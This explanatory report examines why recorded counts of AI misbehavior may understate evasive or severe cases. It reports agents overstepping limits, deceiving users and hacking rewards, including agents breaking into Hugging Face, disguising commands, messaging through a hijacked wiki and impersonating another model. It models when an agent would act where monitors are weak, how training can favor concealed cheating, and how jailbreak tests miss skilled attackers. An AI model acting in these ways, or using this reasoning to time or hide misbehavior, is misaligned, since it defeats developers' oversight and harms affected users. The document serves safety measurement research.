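# Selection effects in measuring AI misbehavior

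## What does it mean to say that the hardest misbehavior is the least measured?

AI misbehavior is any action by an AI system that its developer or user would object to, whether or not the system intended to deceive. A chatbot that explains how to build a weapon is misbehaving, and so is a coding agent that deletes a customer's database. Companies, governments and researchers count such cases to judge how safe a system is and whether newer systems behave better. Their counts include only the cases that a person, test or program detected. If some kinds of misbehavior are easier to detect than others, the counts misrepresent how common each kind is. Statisticians call this a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the chance of recording a case depends on the thing being studied.

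Counts of AI misbehavior come from five sources. In jailbreak tests, testers write inputs meant to get a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found some way past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. Tests before release put a model into staged situations and check what it does. Deception detectors look for signs of lying in a model's text or its internal computations, and *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple detectors of internal states are starting to be used in production. Monitors, which are usually language models, review what AI agents do over long tasks, often along with the chain of thought, the reasoning text that an agent writes before or while it acts. Incident records collect cases from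 ordinary use that a user, a journalist or a company has reported.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, acknowledges that every known method of overseeing AI lets some misbehavior through. How well the counts represent misbehavior overall depends on whether the missed cases resemble the caught ones.

### Four meanings of "hardest"

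The "hardest" misbehavior could mean the most severe, the most evasive, the rarest, or that of the most capable systems. These meanings are easy to confuse because the imagined worst case, a highly capable system that secretly does something catastrophic once, fits all four. Real cases can fit some of them without fitting the rest.

Severity is how much harm a case does or could do. Misbehavior is evasive when it is carried out in a way that makes people less likely to notice it. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched more than 183,000 transcripts of AI conversations and coding sessions posted on X, and identified 698 incidents of scheming (the covert pursuit of goals the user or developer does not share) or related behavior. In one severe incident, the coding agent Claude Code ran a command that wiped out a production system holding two and a half years of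 student submissions, a loss the owner would soon notice. In another, an agent running on the Kimi model failed to start Claude Opus as its user had asked, then pretended to be Opus for seven hours before it confessed. This was evasive but probably did little harm.

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, scores two such qualities separately. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, and grades each for overreach and for deception. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) gives breaking out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, as an example of overreach; erasing evidence and lying to users count as deception. Of the 44 incidents, 25 have elements of both, which leaves many with only one. Overreach differs somewhat from severity, since an agent can go far outside its instructions without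 breaking anything, but scoring overreach and deception separately avoids placing brazen and hidden cases on a single scale.

Capability is a property of an AI system rather than of a particular case of misbehavior. A very capable model can misbehave clumsily, and a weak model's misbehavior can go unnoticed because nobody was looking. More capable models may hide misbehavior better or produce work that is harder for people to check, but this is a guess about cause and effect that needs its own evidence.

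Being rare is different from being hard to recognize. Misbehavior that happens once in a million tasks may be obvious when it happens, but testers who run a thousand tasks will almost certainly not see it. Running more trials fixes that problem, though it doesn't help when a detector misclassifies misbehavior as harmless.

### Recorded counts and true counts

On average, a recorded count equals the true count multiplied by the detection probability, the chance that a given case is noticed and recorded. If this probability is the same for every case, the omissions are random. The record is too small, but its proportions are right apart from chance variation, and anyone who knows the detection probability can divide by it to estimate the true counts. If the probability differs between kinds of cases, the proportions are wrong too.

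Suppose there are 1,000 crude cases and 100 evasive ones, and detectors catch 90% of the crude cases and 5% of the evasive ones with no false alarms. The table compares the result with what would happen if the same detectors missed cases at random.

| | Crude | Evasive | Total | Evasive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 9.1% |
| Recorded, with detection at 90% and 5% | 900 | 5 | 905 | 0.55% |
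| Recorded, with detection at 82.3% throughout | 823 | 82 | 905 | 9.1% |

Both records contain 905 cases, so an observer can't tell from the total which situation they are in. The detectors catch 82% of cases in either row, but this average gives every true case equal weight. Since crude cases outnumber evasive ones ten to one, it mostly reflects how well the detectors do on crude cases. Dividing the 905 recorded cases by 0.823 gives the correct total of 1,100, but dividing the 5 recorded evasive cases by 0.823 gives about 6, when there were 100.

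The distortion depends on the ratio between the two detection probabilities. The record contains one evasive case for every 180 crude ones, when there is actually one for every 10. This factor of 18 is 90% divided by 5%, and it would be the same for any number of cases. An analyst who knew the ratio of detection probabilities could correct the proportions, but the record does not contain it.

Comparing counts over time raises the same difficulty. In Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky imagines a developer that changes how it trains a model and then finds fewer deceptive incidents. The model may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deceiving or at judging when it would get caught. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while running an elaborate operation to hide his doping. Detection can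 also improve, which raises counts. The monthly incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found on X rose 4.9-fold between October 2025 and March 2026, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold. The researchers acknowledge that greater attention and better reporting may explain some of the increase in incidents.

### How good is the detector?

Recall is the share of real cases of misbehavior that a detector catches. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a set of test cases for AI monitors, reports the miss rate, which is the share of real cases that a detector misses. A false positive is a harmless case that a detector flags as misbehavior.

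*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that announce success on a task they have not completed. A simple text classifier, set to flag 10% of all runs, caught 72% of these false claims, while the best language model given the same job caught 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false positives. In 1,000 runs, it would flag 100, about 50 of them correctly, and miss roughly 19 false claims among the other 900.

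A detector can nearly always gain recall by flagging more, but it then raises more false alarms. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) shows how to choose the flagging threshold so that missed detections stay below a chosen limit, and reports finding no existing tool for monitoring language models with such a guarantee. The method sets the threshold using calibration examples, so the guarantee would not cover evasive cases unlike any of those examples.

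A monitor's recall applies only to the activity it looks at. Coverage is the share of an AI system's activity that a monitor looks at. If a monitor reads a randomly chosen half of all runs and catches 80% of the misbehavior in them, the overall detection probability is 40%. Gaps in coverage need not be random, though. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Do AI models want to be monitored?* points out that no monitors were reading the chain of thought on the affected evaluations, and that the misbehavior came to light only after the agents had compromised outside systems. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI also had no purpose-built monitoring to watch the run in real time when agents in one of its own tests exceeded their instructions.

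Calculating recall requires ground truth, which is reliable knowledge of whether each case was misbehavior, obtained independently of the detector under test. Sometimes it is easy to get. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* checks an agent's statement that all tests pass by searching the transcript for a command that ran the tests. If there is none, the statement has no support. Often there is nothing comparable to check. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* warns that researchers then fall back on rules of thumb, which mislabel cases and make the estimates of monitor performance less reliable. A large sample does not necessarily fix this. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* found that, on tests for scheming, simple automated measures made errors that do not average out and that were found only when a person read the runs.

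A common shortcut is to check only the cases that the detector flagged. This produces verification bias, which *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* says makes sensitivity, the medical word for recall, come out too high. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* describes the textbook example, the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy, which settles whether a man has cancer, only when his PSA level is above a threshold such as 4 nanograms per milliliter. Little is known about cancer in men below the threshold, so the data largely exclude the cancers that the test misses.

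In the two-class example, reviewers who opened only flagged cases would confirm 905 of them, learn of no misses, and compute a recall of 100%. The true recall is 82% overall and 5% for evasive cases. To measure recall correctly, the reviewers would need ground truth on some of the cases the detector did not flag, for instance from a random audit.

### What a clean record can rule out

A developer may run a model through thousands of tests, find no sabotage, and want to know how reassuring that result is. Medicine has long had the same problem with side effects. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended a simple formula, the rule of three, to surgeons who were reporting operations with no deaths or complications. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval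 for its probability is about 3/n.

If a behavior occurs in a fraction p of trials, the chance that it appears in none of n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the behavior occurred at any higher rate, the chance of seeing it in none of the trials would be less than 5%.

These calculations assume that the testers notice the behavior whenever it occurs. Epidemiologists trying to show that a population is free of a disease cannot assume this, because their tests miss some infections. The formula in *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* therefore includes the test's sensitivity, or recall. With no false positives, each trial gives a positive result with probability p × recall, so the chance of n clean results is (1 − p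 × recall)ⁿ. The upper limit on p rises to about 3/(n × recall).

For 10,000 clean trials and a recall of 1, the limit is 0.03%, or about one case in 3,300 trials. With a recall of 0.5, it doubles to 0.06%, or about one in 1,700. Over a million similar tasks, a model could misbehave 300 times if recall is 1, or 600 times if it is 0.5, and still be consistent with the test results.

The formula should use the recall for the specific behavior being measured. Using the overall 82% from the two-class example would give a limit of 0.037%. For evasive behavior, where recall is 5%, the same 10,000 clean trials give a limit of 0.6%, which is 16 times as high. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a safety claim to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. In the formula, recall represents how thoroughly they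 looked, and n represents how much they observed.

The trials also have to be independent. Ten thousand trials are often a hundred scenarios run a hundred times each, and runs of one scenario tend to turn out alike. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) corrects for a similar problem in animals that live in herds by dividing the sample size by 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number sampled from each group and ρ measures how alike a group's members are, from 0 to 1. With 100 runs per scenario and a ρ of 0.2, the value in one of the paper's worked examples, the divisor is 20.8. The 10,000 trials are then worth about 480 independent ones, and even a perfect detector can exclude only rates above roughly 0.6%.

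Sampling is also difficult. In *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) write that the simplest surveys for disease rest on three assumptions that usually fail: the test is perfect, every individual is equally likely to be infected, and every individual is equally likely to be tested. A veterinary service can make use of unequal risk by testing the animals most at risk, and an AI tester can concentrate on the situations most likely to provoke misbehavior. But this requires some idea of where the risk lies.

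### A claim that evidence could refute

"The hardest misbehavior is the least measured" is testable if it means that the probability of detection falls as severity, evasiveness or capability rises. Without a prediction like this, the claim can easily become unfalsifiable, because a lack of recorded cases would count as evidence for it. To test it, researchers need cases that are graded for all three factors and have ground truth from outside the detector. They can then compare recall between, say, mild and severe cases that are equally evasive and come from equally capable systems. If recall stays level or rises with severity, the claim is wrong about severity, even if it is right about evasiveness or capability.

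The claim could well be wrong if "hardest" means most severe. Great harm tends to leave victims and traces. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that incident databases built from news reports favor stories that are novel or emotive or that involve serious, measurable harm, and so probably miss technical incidents that hurt nobody. Such a database is more likely to record a severe case than a mild one.

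Measuring evasiveness risks circularity. Evasive behavior is by definition less likely to be noticed than the same act done openly, so the interesting questions are how much less likely and how often the concealment works. An agent may try to hide what it did and do it badly. Researchers therefore have to grade evasiveness by the steps the agent took, such as deleting a log, and not by whether they worked. METR only partly does this. It asks what an agent did to avoid detection, but its grader, a language model, also scores how hard the deception would have been to discover reliably. If monitors turned out to miss the incidents with high deception scores, part of that correlation would come from how the incidents were scored.

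Most of the evidence on capability so far concerns the conditions that make detection possible. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* judged in May 2026 that existing techniques largely work well on current systems, but warned that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track the properties that oversight depends on. By December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported from pre-release tests that several of those properties were weakening. This makes a fall in recall more likely for newer systems, though the report does not measure such a fall.

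Even a very low detection probability does not show that hidden cases exist, because there may be none to detect. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that many practices in research on AI scheming are too weak to support strong claims in either direction. It compares the field with the early attempts to teach apes language, which excited people and then failed through researcher bias and loose standards of evidence. METR's catalogue does not settle the question either, because somebody had noticed all 44 of its incidents. None involved an agent effectively disabling a monitor or erasing evidence from the logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every one. It also says that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

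## Why might the hardest cases escape, and what makes them easier to catch?

A record of misbehavior can make the problem look milder or more severe than it is, depending on the covariance between severity and detection probability. If severe cases tend to be detected less often than mild ones, the covariance is negative and the problem looks milder. If they tend to be detected more often, the covariance is positive and the problem looks more severe.

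Write s for the severity of a case, p for its detection probability, and E for an average over all real cases. A case enters the record with probability p, so cases with a high p weigh more in the recorded average. With no false positives, the mean severity of recorded cases is E[sp]/E[p]. By definition, Cov(s, p) = E[sp] − E[s]E[p]. Substituting for E[sp] gives:

E[s | detected] = E[s] + Cov(s, p)/E[p]

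The last term is the error an analyst makes by treating recorded cases as typical. The table applies the formula to 1,000 cases of severity 1 and 100 cases of severity 10.

| Detection of mild cases | Detection of severe cases | Recorded cases | Cov(s, p) | Recorded mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1,100 | 0 | 1.82 |
| 90% | 5% | 905 | −0.63 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 99% | 599 | +0.36 | 2.49 |

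The true mean severity is 1.82. In the second row, where severe cases usually escape detection, the average recorded case is barely worse than a mild one. In the third row, the detectors miss far more cases overall, but the recorded mean is higher than the true mean.

A higher overall detection rate does not necessarily reduce the error. If the detectors in the second row caught every mild case instead of 90%, the record would grow from 905 cases to 1,005, and its mean severity would fall slightly further below the true mean, to 1.045.

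Survey statisticians use the same formula because people who answer surveys differ from people who don't. *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) credits the covariance result to a 1988 paper by Bethlehem. *Health Estimate Differences Between Six Independent Web Surveys* (2023) breaks the error down further, into the correlation between the two quantities and the spread of each. For AI misbehavior, the spread of severity could matter a great deal because the worst cases may be thousands of times as harmful as ordinary ones. If the 100 severe cases had a severity of 1,000 instead of 10, the true mean would be 92, but detection rates of 90% for ordinary cases and 5% for severe ones would give a recorded mean of 6.5.

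Nonresponse can bias survey estimates in either direction. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) describes a Belgian health survey with a 61% response rate, whose estimate of poor health was 19% lower than that of a census that reached nearly everyone. Volunteers answer surveys more readily than other people, so surveys overestimate volunteering. The report also cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the size of the bias.

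The formula works for evasiveness or capability as well as severity. Evasiveness should covary negatively with detection almost by definition. Severity has no such built-in link, so anyone arguing that severe cases escape has to explain why severity would make them harder to detect.

### Choosing when to act

An agent may misbehave only where it expects to get away with it. Economists have long modeled human offenders this way. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted from 1968), assumes that a person commits an offense if its expected utility exceeds the utility they could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. Expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the person's utility with and without a conviction.

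The same rule can describe an AI agent that decides separately on each occasion whether to act. Suppose that if it acts, a detector catches it with probability p. It loses L if caught, gains G if not, and gets nothing if it does not act. Its expected payoff from acting is (1 − p)G − pL, which is positive only if p is below G/(G + L). For G = 1 and L = 3, the threshold is 0.25.

Now suppose that p varies evenly between 0 and 1 across occasions. The agent acts on the quarter of occasions where p is below 0.25, and on those occasions p averages 0.125, so detectors catch 12.5% of its attempts. A researcher who placed test cases at random across all the occasions would find that the same detectors catch 50%, which overstates their recall on real attempts by a factor of four.

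Harsher penalties reduce misbehavior in this model, but they also make the rest harder to detect. Raising the penalty L from 3 to 9 lowers the threshold to 0.1. Over 1,000 occasions, attempts fall by 60%, from 250 to 100, while detections fall by 84%, from about 31 to 5.

The choice model predicts a negative covariance between detection and severity, with severe acts escaping more often than mild ones, only if the loss from getting caught rises faster with severity than the gain does. If a severe act offers a gain of 9 for the same potential loss of 3, the agent will take risks up to p = 0.75, and detectors will catch 37.5% of its severe attempts, three times the rate for mild ones. If the gain stays at 1 but the potential loss rises to 9, perhaps because developers would shut the system down, detectors will catch only 5%.

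It also requires an agent that weighs consequences, can wait for a good opportunity and has some idea of p. Becker's approach does not require perfect knowledge or very fast calculation, so a rough sense of where the monitors are could be enough. It is much less clear whether current AI models have anything as stable as a G and an L.

### Selection without intent

Concealment can also arise in systems that don't plan anything. The best-known example involves digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for resources such as processing time. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes what happened when the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop such organisms from evolving to replicate faster.

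Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. Performing certain tasks let an organism run its code faster and therefore copy itself faster. Ofria wanted to remove this advantage to study robustness to mutations on its own. The system paused at every mutation, measured how fast the mutant replicated in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

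Replication rates stayed constant for a while, then started to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. These organisms looked harmless in the test but replicated quickly everywhere else.

Ofria then randomized the test inputs to match those of the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates continued to rise because organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could still benefit from the task afterwards. Repeating the test ten times would have stopped nearly all such organisms, but one that performed the task a tenth of the time would still have passed about 35% of the time. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent while the organisms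 were running, and deleting any organism that out-replicated its ancestors.

Muehlhauser (2021), in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, connects this episode with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that a sufficiently intelligent AI with bad goals would realize that it should behave well during testing, and would reveal those goals only once people could no longer stop it. Muehlhauser uses "treacherous turn" for any system that learns to detect testing and hides its unwanted properties until the test is over. Ofria's organisms fit that definition, although they had no goals to conceal and didn't understand that they were being tested. The test deleted the fast replicators it detected, and descendants of the ones it missed filled the population.

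A similar process may be under way in malaria. Most rapid tests used in Africa for the deadliest malaria parasite look for one protein, and parasites that lack the gene for it can escape detection. *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia* studied blood samples from a survey of 12,572 people near Ethiopia's borders and estimated that these tests would miss 9.7% of cases because of the missing gene. It proposes that a policy of treating people who test positive gave the undetectable parasites a strong advantage. However, *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* found that these parasites were already circulating before the tests came into wide use. That is compatible with selection, which only needs some undetectable variants to exist at the start, but it leaves open how much of their later spread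 the tests caused.

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI training. In its mathematical model, a developer withholds the reward whenever a monitor detects cheating. The monitor detects overt cheating with probability d_O and concealed cheating with the lower probability d_K. Concealment also reduces the net reward by c, measured as a fraction of the full reward. Concealed cheating keeps its reward more often than overt cheating, by d_O − d_K, so training favors concealment whenever d_O − d_K > c. If the monitor catches 90% of overt cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, training favors concealment as long as c is less than 60% of the reward.

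In the model, the same penalty can make the AI return to honest work, rather than hide its cheating, on tasks it is confident it can solve honestly. Hochberg did not test the payoff conditions on real language models, though in one earlier experiment a language model trained against a detector kept cheating and stopped revealing its intent.

Selection happens only if behavior varies, the detector's results affect which variants are kept, and training or copying carries those variants forward. An output filter that blocks bad answers does not select for any behavior in the model, because it leaves the model unchanged. Choosing which of several model versions to release is a form of selection, even if no training follows.

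For more severe misbehavior to be detected less often, the pressure on it also has to be greater. This is plausible because developers have more reason to penalize severe misbehavior. In Hochberg's model, adding a fine to the lost reward gives concealed cheating a larger advantage over overt cheating. A large enough fine can eliminate both, but only if the monitor flags concealed cheating more often than it flags honest work. In one of Hochberg's examples, the fine has to exceed 8.7 times the reward.

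### Tests with a ceiling

Testers can also miss the top of a scale because they have built few tests for it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this problem in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. Their model covers dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception, rather than particular cases of misbehavior.

It places every danger on a single scale and orders the tests by the level they can detect. A system has a true level y, which the testers do not know. Tests for levels above y always come out negative, so there are no false positives. Tests for levels at or below y may detect the danger or miss it, and a function r(u) gives the sensitivity of testing at each level u. The testers' estimate is the highest level that any test detects.

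The estimate falls at or below some level a only if every test between a and y fails to detect anything. The probability of this is:

exp(−∫ₐʸ r(u) du)

The integral adds up the sensitivity of all the tests that could have raised the estimate above a. If a is a danger threshold, such as the level at which a company has promised not to release a system, the formula gives the chance that a system past the threshold appears below it.

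If a scale runs from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5, the system at 10 and r at 0.5 throughout, the testers miss the crossing with probability exp(−2.5), or about 8%. If testing is thinner above level 6, so that r drops to 0.1 there, the integral becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, and the chance of missing the crossing rises to about 41%. With the threshold at level 8, the whole range from the threshold to the system is thinly tested. The chance of a miss is then about 82%, and better tests below level 8 would not change it.

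The gap between estimated and true danger also grows. With the drop at level 6, the average estimate is about 4.1 for a system at level 6 and about 5.4 for a system at level 10. Danger rises by four units but the estimate rises by only about 1.3, so progress toward the most dangerous systems would look like a slowdown. If r had stayed at 0.5, the average estimate at level 10 would have been about 8.

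The result depends on tests becoming sparser or less sensitive as danger rises. Bova and colleagues give reasons to expect this, including that such tests are technically difficult and that commercial competition leaves less time to build them. They also describe a case in which tests become more sensitive instead. A model that has only begun to acquire a skill may show it in a few well-suited situations, and testers find the skill more easily once the model has mastered it and shows it in many. If the skill is deception, sensitivity may fall again once the model can deceive during the tests.

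Testers also partly control where the ceiling is. If they concentrate on severe dangers and neglect mild ones, the pattern reverses. In the simulations, testers who did this estimated danger poorly on the way up to the threshold, so Bova and colleagues recommend dividing resources between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and that r is difficult to work out for real tests. Real dangers do not fall on one scale, and tests that share a flaw may fail together.

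### Deciding what to report

The detection probability p is the chance that somebody notices a case multiplied by the chance that they then report it. Even if severe cases are easier to notice, people's reluctance to report them can make the covariance between severity and p negative.

In the earlier example, observers notice 50% of mild cases and 99% of severe ones. If they report 80% of the mild cases they notice but only 20% of the severe ones, the record will contain 400 mild cases and about 20 severe ones. Mean severity in the record will be 1.42, compared with 1.82 among all cases and 2.49 among all noticed cases.

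A severe case will be withheld only if whoever notices it expects to be harmed by reporting it and can keep it quiet. Companies that develop AI often have both the motive and the opportunity. Hochberg points out that they hold most of the evidence and choose what the public learns and when. OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew weeks before any press coverage that the company's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum to exchange messages.

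Becker's rule can also describe this decision. A company that weighs only its own interests will stay silent if the embarrassment it avoids outweighs the risk that outsiders will find out. That risk is small for an incident confined to the company's own computers and much larger for one with outside victims. People can also have good reasons to report severe cases first, such as legal duties or a wish to warn others, and they may not think mild cases are worth the effort.

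### What makes severe cases easier to catch

Severe harm often leaves signs that people notice without monitoring, such as missing data or an angry customer. It also attracts investigators. Becker cites estimates from the 1960s that American police and courts spent about $500 per reported major felony and almost $1,000 per murder.

According to *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks*, surveillance databases at the start of an outbreak typically contain the people with the worst symptoms, because those people seek care, enter hospital or die. The share of recorded patients who die is therefore higher than the share of all infected people who die. Laboratory testing can correct this bias if it finds mild cases, or make it worse if severely ill patients are more likely to get a test. Either way, epidemiologists need data from another source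 to estimate the size of the error.

When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI recognized them as its own only after Hugging Face had announced the incident, Hochberg notes. An equally unauthorized action that stayed within OpenAI's systems would have had no outside victim to announce it.

Traces help only when harm has occurred and people can connect it to its cause. They don't help catch a failed attempt at something catastrophic, or a hidden flaw that an agent has planted in software and nobody has yet exploited. A severity scale that counts potential harm will include many such cases, so the covariance could be positive for harm that has happened and negative for harm that could still happen.

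Elaborate schemes also give detectors more chances to catch them, because they take more steps. If an attempt takes m steps, and each step independently has a probability d of giving it away, detectors will catch it with probability 1 − (1 − d)ᵐ. If d is 5%, they catch 5% of one-step attempts and 64% of twenty-step attempts. An agent would have to reduce the risk per step to about 0.26% to bring the risk of a twenty-step attempt down to 5%. Some evidence from monitoring also suggests that complex attempts are easier to catch.

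This argument's weak point is its assumption that each step gives a monitor an independent chance to catch the scheme. If a monitor doesn't understand one step of a twenty-step scheme, it may not understand the other nineteen either. Agents might also divide a plan so that each part looks harmless, and a monitor that reviews the parts one at a time would then see little that looks suspicious. Complexity makes a scheme easier to catch only if the individual steps look suspicious or someone can see how they fit together.

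A very effective scheme can be easy to detect. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* that AI reviewers missed 0.4% of the highest-scoring cheats, 6.5% of all confirmed cheats and about 20% of the most novel ones.

Finally, an agent cannot exploit differences in p it does not know about. Suppose it knows only that p averages 0.5. With G = 1 and L = 3, it will never act, because 0.5 is above its threshold of 0.25. With G = 3 and L = 1, its threshold is 0.75, so it will always act, and detectors will catch half of its attempts. If it had these same payoffs but knew p exactly on each occasion, it would avoid the riskiest quarter of occasions, and detectors would catch 37.5% of its attempts.

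The agents in the July incident wrongly believed that the evaluation's scorer would audit their transcripts, and in about 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined, they managed to disguise some of the commands they had run. But they discussed the tampering openly in their reasoning, and OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. More capable agents may be better at judging who is checking them. Even when agents don't know p, selection can favor behavior that escapes detection, since Ofria's organisms got past two versions of a test without estimating anything.

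## Do jailbreak tests measure the strongest attackers?

The result of a jailbreak test depends on the skill of the person or program playing the attacker. A jailbreak that the testers didn't find does not appear in the results, even if someone else already uses it. Testers usually report either the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeded or the time an expert took to find the first successful attack.

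The share of requests on which an attack succeeds is called the attack success rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a request commonly counts as a success if any of several answers passes the grader. The rate therefore means little unless the testers also report the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, an attack that works 1% of the time would score 1% with one attempt and about 60% with 90.

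The effect can be large even without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2-7B, an old open model. They used a grader that scores how specific and convincing an answer is. It found no successes when they collected one answer per request, but at least one success for half of the requests when they collected 100 answers per request.

### Fixed prompts and adaptive attackers

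Many tests use a fixed list of prompts that worked on earlier models. Developers can train a model to refuse prompts like those on the list, but a real attacker whose prompt fails will try another. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defenses and got past most of them over 90% of the time. The original tests of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

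Before launching GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced its older jailbreak benchmark with a harder one in which the attacker adapts over the course of a conversation, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for both fixed prompts and adaptive attackers. In the adaptive test, a model facing n attacks passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

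The fixed prompts have their own selection effect, because OpenAI produced them with attacker models instructed to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI therefore expected those earlier models to score badly. Suppose two models are equally robust, and each complies with a random 10% of all possible prompts. On a test made only of prompts that worked on the first model, the first would refuse 0% and the second 90%. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI chose those prompts in the same way, part of the gap comes from how they were chosen. However, the system card's jailbreak tests left out the classifiers that OpenAI runs alongside the released model, so they make the product look easier to jailbreak than it is.

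*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, measured how much an attacker's skill matters. It tested 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 guided by experts. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five dangerous fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

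| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Expert guidance made a combination about 12 times as likely to work on Grok and 26 times as likely to work on Gemini. But the random search had already found where these two models were weak. Across the ten pairings of model and field, the success rates of the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.93. A test without expert guidance can apparently find the weak points and still greatly understate how easily an expert could exploit them.

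The zeros are harder to interpret. If 1,000 random combinations produce no successes, the success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by the rule of three. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so as many as 300,000 combinations could work if the 1,000 were representative. Timm and colleagues therefore give only a lower bound on the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They also left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, which they consider powerful but often more expensive. Their automated judge missed 24.7% of the successes on one model.

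### Expert hours

AISI has its own experts attack a system until they succeed. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system and more than 7 hours in the later one. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems.

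Expert time is a better measure than a success rate of the effort a determined attacker would need, but it also depends on what other people have already published. The 10-minute attack used a publicly known vulnerability, and the time does not include the work of discovering it. The second attack had to be new. If its method became public, the next attacker might need only minutes, at least until the developer fixed the problem.

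Luck also affects how long an attack takes. If an expert has the same chance of success in every hour, a single success after 7 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average of about 2 to 280 hours. For a success after 10 minutes, the range is about 3 minutes to 6.6 hours. These ranges overlap, so one pair of times gives only a rough idea of how much the defenses improved. Having several experts attack each system separately would give a better estimate.

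The improvement is also narrow. AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack, and attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort a company puts into them. Companies have put most of that effort into preventing biological misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, an AISI speaker estimates that jailbreaking one model takes about 5 hours for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones.

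The time testers spend affects which jailbreaks they record. A tester who spends one hour on each category of request would probably break all the lightly defended ones and fail on biology. The results would contain many milder jailbreaks and none of the most severe kind. That is partly accurate, because the biological safeguards are stronger. But the results would not show that a few more hours of work could break them.

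### Anthropic's two contests

Companies also pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks. Anthropic ran one such bounty to test classifiers that screen a Claude model's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that 800 people applied. Anthropic invited 405 of them based on experience, availability and ethical judgment, and estimates that 183 actively participated.

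Participants had about two months to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The top reward was $15,000. None of the 113 reports participants sent in contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report had answers to more than five.

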